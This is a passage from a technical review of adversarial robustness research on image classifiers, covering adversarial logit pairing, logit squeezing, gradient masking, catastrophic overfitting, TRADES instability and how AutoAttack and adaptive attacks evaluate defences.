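Engstrom and colleagues started with the released model's evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 steps lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. Under targeted attack at 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

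The attack was not tailored to ALP. Engstrom and colleagues found that it generally needed more steps on the ALP model than on an ordinary network, but still succeeded. At the full limit, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy. Plots of the loss around individual images were sometimes bumpier for the ALP model, with a dip close to the clean image. A ten-step test could not show whether the ALP model had stopped the attack or only slowed it.

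They also criticised the training objective on two counts. The min-max objective uses only the loss on attacked images, whereas ALP also minimises the loss on clean ones. ALP's training attack is targeted, so it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct class, as the theory requires. They further criticised Kannan and colleagues for testing only against targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand because the attacker has to reach one particular class.

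Mosbach and colleagues later tested the criticism of targeted training on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained networks without logit pairing on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Under their strongest random-target attack, the network trained on untargeted attacks had 17.9% accuracy, and the one trained on targeted attacks had 9.4%. With fully attacked batches, untargeted training gave 12.5% and targeted training gave 16.3%. However, the untargeted network in that second comparison had only 19.6% accuracy on clean images, so it had learned the task poorly. The criticism holds for the half-clean batches that Kannan and colleagues recommended, but is unsettled otherwise.

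### Which model had failed?

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the published numbers came from different models, which they had not released and were investigating. This was a fair point, since according to the notes to Engstrom's code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the broken model was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64-by-64-pixel images, while the published results were for Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. Mosbach and colleagues add that the broken model's classification loss used only clean images. The published recipe used equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

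Mosbach and colleagues attacked another released model, which Kannan and colleagues had trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. It too had learned to classify from clean images only. Under a ten-step attack, the ALP model scored 31.8%, while a network that Mosbach and colleagues had trained on attacked images without pairing scored 25.5%. With 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, the ALP model fell to 3.6% and the other network to 16.3%.

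The nearest thing to a test of the published recipe came from Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained a ResNet-101 on full ImageNet with settings close to those in the ALP paper, including a ten-step training attack. They then changed the settings one at a time until they reached their own, and tested every network with targeted PGD at the same limit of 16/255. Three of their eight networks show most of what happened:

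| ALP training settings | 10-step attack | 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the published recipe | 38.1% | 2.1% |
| New optimiser, learning rate, starting points, GPU count and a deeper network | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| The same, with a 30-step training attack | 48.8% | 23.0% |

The first row makes it unlikely that the unreleased models were robust, because their recipe, or something very near it, does well against a ten-step attack but collapses against a 2,000-step one. The last two rows show why a short attack is a poor guide to robustness. Lengthening the training attack from 10 to 30 steps changed the ten-step score by 1.5 points and the 2,000-step score by 19.7. One of the intermediate networks had the best ten-step score, 50.2%, but an accuracy of only 0.8% under the long attack.

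Later papers differ on the ALP paper's publication status. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, list it under NIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, while Xie and Yuille cite it only as a preprint. Neither paper mentions a withdrawal.

### A baseline of 3.9%

Even if the 27.9% had been a tight bound, the claim that pairing helps would still have depended on comparing it with the 3.9% baseline, which was far below what adversarial training can achieve on ImageNet. Within the year, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 without pairing and measured 49.7% accuracy against ten-step targeted PGD at the same perturbation limit. A deeper network, ResNet-152, reached 52.5%, and still had 39.2% when the attack ran for 2,000 steps.

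They caution that the comparison with ALP is between whole systems, because their networks, training schedule and implementation all differed from those of Kannan and colleagues. They trained only on attacked images, using a 30-step attack, which took about 38 hours on 128 GPUs for the smaller network. None of these differences involves a new loss term, but together they gained more than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues had credited to pairing.

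Xie and Yuille's experiments isolate the contribution of pairing much better, because they trained ResNet-152 with and without it in a single framework. The scores are accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, worked out from the differences they report:

| Steps in the training attack | Clean and attacked images | The same, with pairing | Attacked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 35.9% |
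| 10 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 23.0% | 39.2% |

With the ten-step training attack that Kannan and colleagues used, pairing added 0.1 points, while removing the clean images added 33.6. Pairing helped more with longer training attacks, adding up to 5.6 points at 20 steps, but its effect was always much smaller than that of removing the clean images.

Xie and Yuille traced most of the damage to their networks' batch normalisation, although the result at first seems to support Engstrom's broader objection to training on clean images. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a layer by their mean and variance. During training it computes these over the current batch, and at test time it uses fixed averages collected during training. Clean and attacked images produce noticeably different means and variances at this perturbation limit, so averages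 over a mixture fit neither kind well.

The network trained on both clean and attacked images reached 38.3% robust accuracy when batch normalisation kept separate statistics for each kind and testing used those for attacked images. This was almost level with training on attacked images alone. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately gave 39.0%, so clean images in the loss are not harmful in themselves. With separate statistics, adding pairing lowered robust accuracy from 38.3% to 35.3% and raised clean accuracy from 64.4% to 65.9%. The small benefit of pairing in the table may have come from partly compensating for a normalisation problem, since it disappeared once that problem was fixed.

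The normalisation problem does not always occur. Xie and Yuille found that ImageNet networks trained on both clean and adversarial images withstood long attacks when the perturbation limit was 8/255 instead of 16/255.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues proposed two methods for training without an attack. Clean logit pairing adds the penalty $\lambda\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2$ for a random pair of clean images, and logit squeezing adds $\lambda\|z(x)\|_2^2$. Both train the network on images with random Gaussian noise.

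These penalties were attractive because they add almost nothing to training time, while adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes roughly $k$ times as long as normal training. Their scores also looked respectable. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

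It is odd that pairing images of different classes helps, because a penalty that pulls the logits of a 3 and a 7 together gives the network no information about which perturbations are harmless. Kannan and colleagues also found that noise without any penalty raised PGD accuracy on MNIST from almost nothing to about 25%. They took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might improve robustness.

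Mosbach and colleagues had no released models of these two methods to test, so they trained their own. They then varied the PGD attack's step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. On MNIST, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, and the standard attack took 40 steps of 2.55.

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
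|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD-AT | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, taking more and larger steps lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and adding restarts lowered it by another 34.0, so neither change alone would have shown how weak the defence was. Forty steps of 2.55 can move a pixel by at most 102, but the allowed range is up to 153 wide, so an attack starting at the wrong end cannot reach the other. Steps of 50 also let the attack jump across small bumps in the loss.

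The restarts matter because the attack succeeds on some images only from a few starting points. Mosbach and colleagues ran the attack 10,000 times on single images against the clean logit pairing network and plotted the final losses. They marked the value $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ because any loss above it means the image is misclassified. The correct class then has a probability below 0.1, and the other nine digits share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must have a higher probability. Nearly every run exceeded this value for some images, but only a small fraction did for others. An evaluator who ran the attack once would most likely have recorded those other images as robust.

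Changing the kind of attack did not lower accuracy much by itself. A single run of SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients, reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%. This is lower than under standard PGD but far above 5.0%. The heavy PGD attack takes much more computation. For an image on which every run fails, its 10,000 runs of 200 steps require two million gradient computations, compared with 40 in the standard test.

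On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network also lost its early lead over adversarial training under the stronger attack. The network trained with clean logit pairing fell from 2.8% to 0.0%.

### Pairing added to adversarial training

The evidence about ALP itself is more mixed, and the answer depends on what else is in the training batch. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with and without pairing, on batches that were either half or fully attacked. These are the accuracies under their strongest attack, with the change in clean accuracy in the last column:

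| Dataset and training batch | Without pairing | With pairing | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half attacked | 88.2% | 89.9% | −0.8 |
| MNIST, fully attacked | 88.0% | 85.7% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% | −3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, half attacked | 9.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, fully attacked | 16.3% | 16.5% | −4.2 |

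Pairing helped in all three half-attacked comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. In the fully attacked ones, the differences were −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points, and the last two are too small to be meaningful on 1,000 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, where the difference was +0.2, pairing also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

The Tiny ImageNet results also depend on the test attack. The table uses random target classes. When the attack instead targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, pairing lowered the fully attacked recipe's score from 21.8% to 19.7% but still raised the half-attacked recipe's score from 13.3% to 17.4%.

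Pairing plausibly compensates for the clean half of the batch. The classification loss on clean images does not directly improve robustness, but pairing ties those images to their attacked copies. When the classification loss uses only attacked images, the penalty has less to add. But Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the gains they measured are real robustness or a remaining distortion of the loss surface that their strongest attack did not overcome.

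Mosbach's most surprising results came from combining pairing with classification on clean images only, the recipe behind the model that Engstrom and colleagues broke. Under the strongest attack, it reached 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than any of the networks in the table, and 88.9% on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 0.8% when trained with the targeted attack that Kannan and colleagues used, and 1.4% when trained with an untargeted one. Someone testing the recipe on only one dataset would have recommended it if they chose CIFAR-10 and called it worthless if they chose ImageNet.

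A later comparison with AutoAttack shows a similar split between datasets. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), ALP scored 37.7% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, against 34.5% for PGD adversarial training. ALP's clean accuracy was lower, at 74.5% against 78.7%. Adversarial training did better under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss, scoring 52.1% against 49.8% for ALP. On ImageNet, both methods had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack, with 0.0% for ALP and 0.2% for adversarial training.

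## How can a loss term raise the score without making the model harder to fool?

Logit squeezing raised accuracy under standard PGD, but a heavier version of the same attack removed nearly all of the gain. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradients rarely led standard PGD to them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented as white-box robust at a 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD-AT, also among the nine, did not rely on it.

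In those seven defences, part of the design, such as an operation without a derivative or a random change to each image, spoiled the gradient. An added loss term doesn't put anything like that into the network, so any gradient masking has to develop during training, where it lowers the loss just as real robustness does.

### Very large logits

Very large logits can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy, $L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, until PGD stops working. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the correct class only, so

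$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad(i\neq y)$$

Take logits of (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, and multiply them by 10 and by 100:

| Logits | $p_1$ | True-class component, $p_1-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | −0.335 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.999955 | −0.000045 |
| (200, 100, 0) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the exact component is about $-4\times10^{-44}$. Networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_1$ rounds to 1 and the component becomes exactly zero. The component for the second class is too small for 32-bit numbers to store at full precision, and many processors round it to zero.

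The tiny component in the middle row does not hinder PGD, which uses only the sign of each derivative. Croce and Hein explain that the attack fails when the derivative becomes exactly zero, because its sign is then also zero and the pixel value does not change. PGD therefore works over a wide range of logit sizes and then fails abruptly. In this example, $p_1$ rounds to 1 once the correct class leads by about 17, but the second class still gives PGD a direction to step in until the lead approaches 90 or 100.

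Croce and Hein showed the failure on a CIFAR-10 network trained by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation limit of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the same attack much more effective.

On the full test set, the network's clean accuracy was 81.3%. An improved version of PGD that still maximized cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. PGD on cross-entropy can therefore greatly overestimate robust accuracy. However, Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, only 3 points above the AutoAttack result, so they had not relied on the failing attack.

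Dividing the logits by a constant is a good test because it leaves every prediction, and therefore the true robustness, unchanged. If accuracy under attack falls when the logits shrink, the earlier score was too high. The DLR loss, which AutoAttack uses in one of its attacks, removes this dependence on scale. Another sign of an inflated score is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking, since a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, reduced the Atzmon network's accuracy to 48.0%, more than 30 points below its accuracy under the gradient attack on cross-entropy.

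The margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues could push a network towards this problem because its gradient favours larger logits. Logit squeezing makes logits smaller, so its inflated scores need a different explanation.

### Many small peaks in the loss

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss of their logit-squeezed and logit-paired networks over a plane spanned by two random directions through an image. The plots could contain many local maxima. Gradients exist everywhere on such a surface and can be large, but they point towards whichever peak is nearby. PGD may therefore end on a peak where the loss is too low for a misclassification.

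Suppose that an adversarial example exists for some image, but only a fraction $q$ of the starting points lead PGD to it. The chance that at least one of $r$ runs finds it is

$$1-(1-q)^r$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, a single run succeeds 0.1% of the time, at least one of 100 runs succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 runs almost always succeeds. A single run therefore measures how common the good starting points are, but robustness depends on whether any adversarial example exists. A loss term that makes good starting points ten times rarer would raise the single-run score without removing a single adversarial example.

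A score that keeps falling as the evaluator adds restarts or changes the step size is a sign that the original attack was too weak. Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching a grid of step sizes and step counts for this reason. Restarts also lowered the score of their PGD-AT network on MNIST, but far less than that of the logit-squeezed one, so the size of the fall matters. Athalye and colleagues also suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If any of them is an adversarial example on an image where the gradient attack failed, the problem is with the attack.

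These experiments establish that the surface is distorted, but not how a penalty on the size of the logits distorts it.

### Robustness to the training attack alone

A network trained on single-step FGSM examples can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while staying robust to FGSM. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked the process in a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. By iteration 60,000, PGD raised it far more than FGSM at the training limit of 8/255, and the loss surface curved sharply near the images. Networks trained on PGD examples showed no such curvature, and the gap between the two attacks stayed small throughout training.

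FGSM can fail when the loss curves sharply because it relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the first gradient. Suppose the loss in this direction is 0.2 at the clean image, climbs to 2.5 at a distance of 3/255, and falls back to 0.3 at 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the network still classifies the image correctly. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. Training on the FGSM example doesn't teach the network to resist attacks near the peak, so the network remains vulnerable there even though its training loss is low.

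A loss that doesn't rise steadily as the perturbation grows is a sign of this problem. When Vivek and Babu plotted average loss under FGSM against perturbation size, it rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. Small gradients would be the wrong sign to look for, because *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that gradients grew by several orders of magnitude after the collapse.

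The collapse can also depend sharply on the perturbation limit. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of limits and attacked each at the limit used to train it, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. FGSM training gave 56.3% accuracy under attack at 6/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, while clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4%. When FGSM started from a random point, accuracy under attack was still 46.1% at 8/255 but fell to 0.0% at 10/255.

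They then tested two regularisers by Sriramanan and colleagues, GAT and NuAT, which penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Both come with a single-step attack of their own. For comparison, de Jorge and colleagues also added each term to N-FGSM, their own single-step method. N-FGSM first adds random noise of up to twice the perturbation limit, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping the result back into the allowed region. The table gives accuracy under the same PGD attack:

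| Training method | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, no added term | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| GAT | 50.98% | 43.34% | 14.93% | 1.25% |
| GAT term with N-FGSM | 51.80% | 44.97% | 38.71% | 27.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 34.35% | 17.54% | 3.29% |
| NuAT term with N-FGSM | 51.12% | 44.62% | 38.24% | 29.19% |

GAT and NuAT both beat plain N-FGSM at 8/255, the usual perturbation limit, but they have almost no robustness left at 16/255. Both remain robust when N-FGSM generates the training examples, so the loss terms themselves don't cause the failure. But the terms don't prevent catastrophic overfitting on their own, at least at the default settings de Jorge and colleagues used. A larger coefficient at the larger limits might have helped.

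This failure can be detected from clean accuracy, without running an attack. A larger limit makes the training task harder, so clean accuracy should fall. When the limit increased from 10/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 63.2% with N-FGSM but rose from 73.7% to 82.2% with GAT.

Using more steps in the training attack makes a collapse less likely but does not rule it out. Training with two-step PGD averaged 38.1% accuracy at 12/255 and 9.6% at 16/255. The standard deviation between runs at 16/255 was 13.4 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

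### Runs that differ only in the random seed

TRADES trains with a multi-step attack and has served as a standard baseline for years. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it too can mask gradients, in some runs but not in others with identical settings. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a limit of 8/255, $\beta=3$, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1. These two runs differ only in the random seed:

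| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

The unstable run leads by 4.3 points under PGD but trails by 9.9 under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone accounts for most of the drop, which is the same sign of masking as in the Atzmon network. Checkpoint selection makes the problem worse, because Li and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, which favours checkpoints whose gradients mislead PGD.

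They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100, with the same constant learning rate, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $\beta=3$ | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| $\beta=6$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training was more stable with a lower learning rate in some settings. With $\beta=3$ and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. Training was also more stable with fewer classes. With $\beta=1$ and batches of 256, one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at $\beta=1$ and all three at $\beta=3$.

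Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas published recipes usually lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it on CIFAR-100, all three runs with $\beta=1$ were still unstable, but all three with $\beta=3$ were stable. If the chance of instability had remained at seven in ten, the probability of three stable runs in a row would have been about 3%, so lowering the learning rate probably helps.

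In the runs with a falling learning rate, choosing the coefficient by clean and PGD accuracy would favor $\beta=1$ over $\beta=6$, even though $\beta=1$ does much worse under AutoAttack. With $\beta=1$, average clean accuracy was 62.7% and PGD accuracy was 28.8%. With $\beta=6$, they were 55.7% and 29.4%. So $\beta=1$ gains 7 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.6 points under PGD, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 4.8%, compared with 24.4% for $\beta=6$.

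Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for multi-class classification. Their results support this for small coefficients and many classes. With the common $\beta=6$ on CIFAR-10, none of their six runs was unstable. This is reassuring, but with so few runs the failure rate could still be as high as about 39% at the 95% confidence level.

#### Why TRADES becomes unstable

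The TRADES attack raises the same divergence that training lowers. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this attack, and that gradient-based attacks then can't easily change its logits much. In an unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images suddenly came close to accuracy on clean ones. In some epochs it was higher, which means the attack was making images easier to classify. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the divergence term also spiked in several batches, while the weight gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady.

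The best evidence comes from changing the attack. Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but generated the training examples with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, which uses the correct label. The large gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores disappeared, with averages of 24.2% and 20.0% respectively. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points compared with regular TRADES runs. This suggests that the cause is the interaction between the loss and its matching attack rather than the divergence term alone. But it doesn't explain why the failure is more common when $\beta$ is small. If overfitting to the divergence were the whole cause, one might expect a larger weight on it to make the failure more common.

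#### Detecting and repairing an unstable run

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues measure how far the attack is from finishing its work. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the attacked image $x^k$, and $x^0$ for the clean image, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

If a pixel value has a gradient of 0.5 and a perturbation limit of 8, and the attack has raised it by 3, the convergence measure is $8\times0.5-3\times0.5=2.5$. This is the loss that the remaining 5 units would add if the loss were linear. A high value means that the attack has not converged, and the measure reaches zero when the pixel value has changed by +8. It is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the gradient masking that very large logits cause.

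Some unstable runs recovered without help, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one such run, FOSC fell to almost zero in the same epoch in which clean training accuracy dipped slightly. They suspect that a difficult batch caused a large update that moved the weights out of the bad region. Their remedy imitates this. If FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, they reject that checkpoint and add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. When they repeated the unstable runs with the same seeds and this remedy, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with regular runs. PGD accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, so the remedy would have seemed harmful if judged by PGD alone.

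### A smoother surface with real robustness

A loss term can reshape the loss surface and still make the network harder to fool, as GradAlign does. It adds a penalty to FGSM training that keeps the gradients around an image aligned, and so keeps the loss close to linear. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, FGSM training alone scored 0.0% under AutoAttack and GradAlign scored 44.1%. The penalty made the single-step attack useful for training again. N-FGSM produced a similarly linear surface and scored 44.4% without any penalty.

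Models trained with penalties on the shape of the loss have also kept most of their reported robustness in independent tests. The LLR model, whose training penalises departures of the loss from a straight line, scored 52.84% when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it. Its developers had reported 52.81%, after an evaluation that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Two models trained with CURE, the curvature penalty, scored 2.9 and 2.6 points below their reported results, compared with a drop of 3.0 points for the PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues.

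Smoothing the loss doesn't always prevent instability either. Li and colleagues tried to stabilize TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights during training to flatten the loss around them. All ten runs with $\beta=3$ became unstable, compared with seven of ten without it. They suspect that small rugged areas remained even though the loss surface was flatter overall.

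A plot of the loss can miss such areas because it shows only two directions out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-sized image. It can also look smooth just because the logits are large. Scaling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (200, 100, 0) leaves the decision boundary where it was, but the computed loss becomes exactly zero at the image. It stays zero until the perturbation has removed most of the correct class's lead, so the plot looks flat.

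## What makes an attack strong enough to test a new loss?

A plot of the loss can miss the places where an attack gets stuck, so the evidence for a new loss has to come from attacking the trained network. Plain PGD is awkward for this because its user chooses the step size, the number of steps and the objective, and settings that work against the baseline may fail against the network trained with the new loss. In 2020, Croce and Hein fixed all of these choices in advance in AutoAttack, which combines two runs of an improved PGD with different objectives, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients.

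### A version of PGD that sets its own step size

The improved version is Auto-PGD, or APGD. Its first step is twice the perturbation limit. In the earlier example, the pixel value of 120 may move between 112 and 128. A step of 16 covers that full range, so the value lands at one end wherever it starts. From 125, with a positive derivative, it would go to 141, and the projection clips it to 128.

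From the second step onwards, APGD adds momentum. It computes an ordinary PGD step $z^{(k+1)}$ and then moves to

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

If the derivative is now negative, an ordinary step would move the value from 128 to 112. Its last move was +3, so APGD moves it to $128-12+0.75=116.75$ instead. The momentum damps the swings that such large steps would cause.

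The step size then shrinks, but only when the attack stops making progress. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval, that means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

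The second condition catches cycles. A run that climbs for four steps, drops back on the fifth and repeats would pass the 75% test every time without making overall progress. After each halving, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is a sixteenth of a unit. The early steps therefore explore the whole allowed region, and the late ones refine the best point. The user chooses only the number of steps.

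Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The table gives the average accuracy under APGD and under the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of a quarter of the limit. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Objective | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Lead of the correct class (Carlini–Wagner) | 50.42% | 49.46% |
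| DLR loss | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Automatic step sizes lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other objectives lowered it by four or five.

### An objective that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits can round the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$, measures the correct class's lead directly and avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides that lead by another difference of logits:

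$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. For logits of (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the loss is $(1-2)/(2-0)=-0.5$. Multiplying the logits to get (20, 10, 0) or (200, 100, 0) leaves the loss at −0.5, as does adding a constant to every logit. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. For example, logits of (1, 2, 0) give +0.5.

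DLR is an imperfect measure of how close an attack is to success. If the third logit in the example falls from 0 to −1, the loss rises from −0.50 to −0.33, although the correct class still leads by 1. This seems to do little harm in practice. On individual models, attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and at most 5 points less.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which pushes towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

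$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest logit. In that case, while the network still classifies the image correctly, the original denominator would equal the numerator with its sign reversed, and the loss would stay at −1, with zero gradient. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

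An untargeted attack tends to push the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be the easiest one to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, nine targeted runs lowered accuracy more than five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points. On MNIST, untargeted runs were mostly stronger.

### FAB, Square Attack and the combined score

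FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and it succeeds if that perturbation is within the limit. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not stop it. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version with nine target classes.

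Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

None of the four attacks is reliable alone. The last column below shows how far each one fell short of the best of the four on its worst model:

| Attack | Effort per image | Uses gradients? | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | Yes | 89 points |
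| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | Yes | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | Yes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | No | 70 points |

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 6. Each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 40%. Attacks with similar scores can therefore lower accuracy further when combined if they succeed on different images.

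### Designing an attack for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues approached the same problem by hand. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and, using only existing techniques, lowered the accuracy of every one well below the published figure. Nearly all the original papers had already tried an adaptive attack. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one.

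They first read the defence's paper and source code to guess why the defence might still fail. They then build an objective around that guess, choose an optimiser, and repeat the process using what they learned from failed attempts. The attack should cover the whole defence, so if every operation from pixels to prediction is differentiable, the gradient should pass through all of them. The attack objective should include extra terms only if the attack fails without them.

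They consider the objective most important. It should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Cross-entropy does not quite meet this standard. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.20 and each of the nine others with about 0.09. The loss is 1.61, and the network still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the network now misclassifies the input. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation. The DLR and Carlini–Wagner losses are positive only for the second.

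A good objective can still be hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with a black-box search than with gradients, even though they had full access to the weights. They recommend starting with something close to plain gradient steps, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claim that such combinations beat either part. The combinations were less robust because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples. An added loss term can weaken the training attack in the same way.

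### Is a fixed attack enough?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and each attack had to be tuned to its target.

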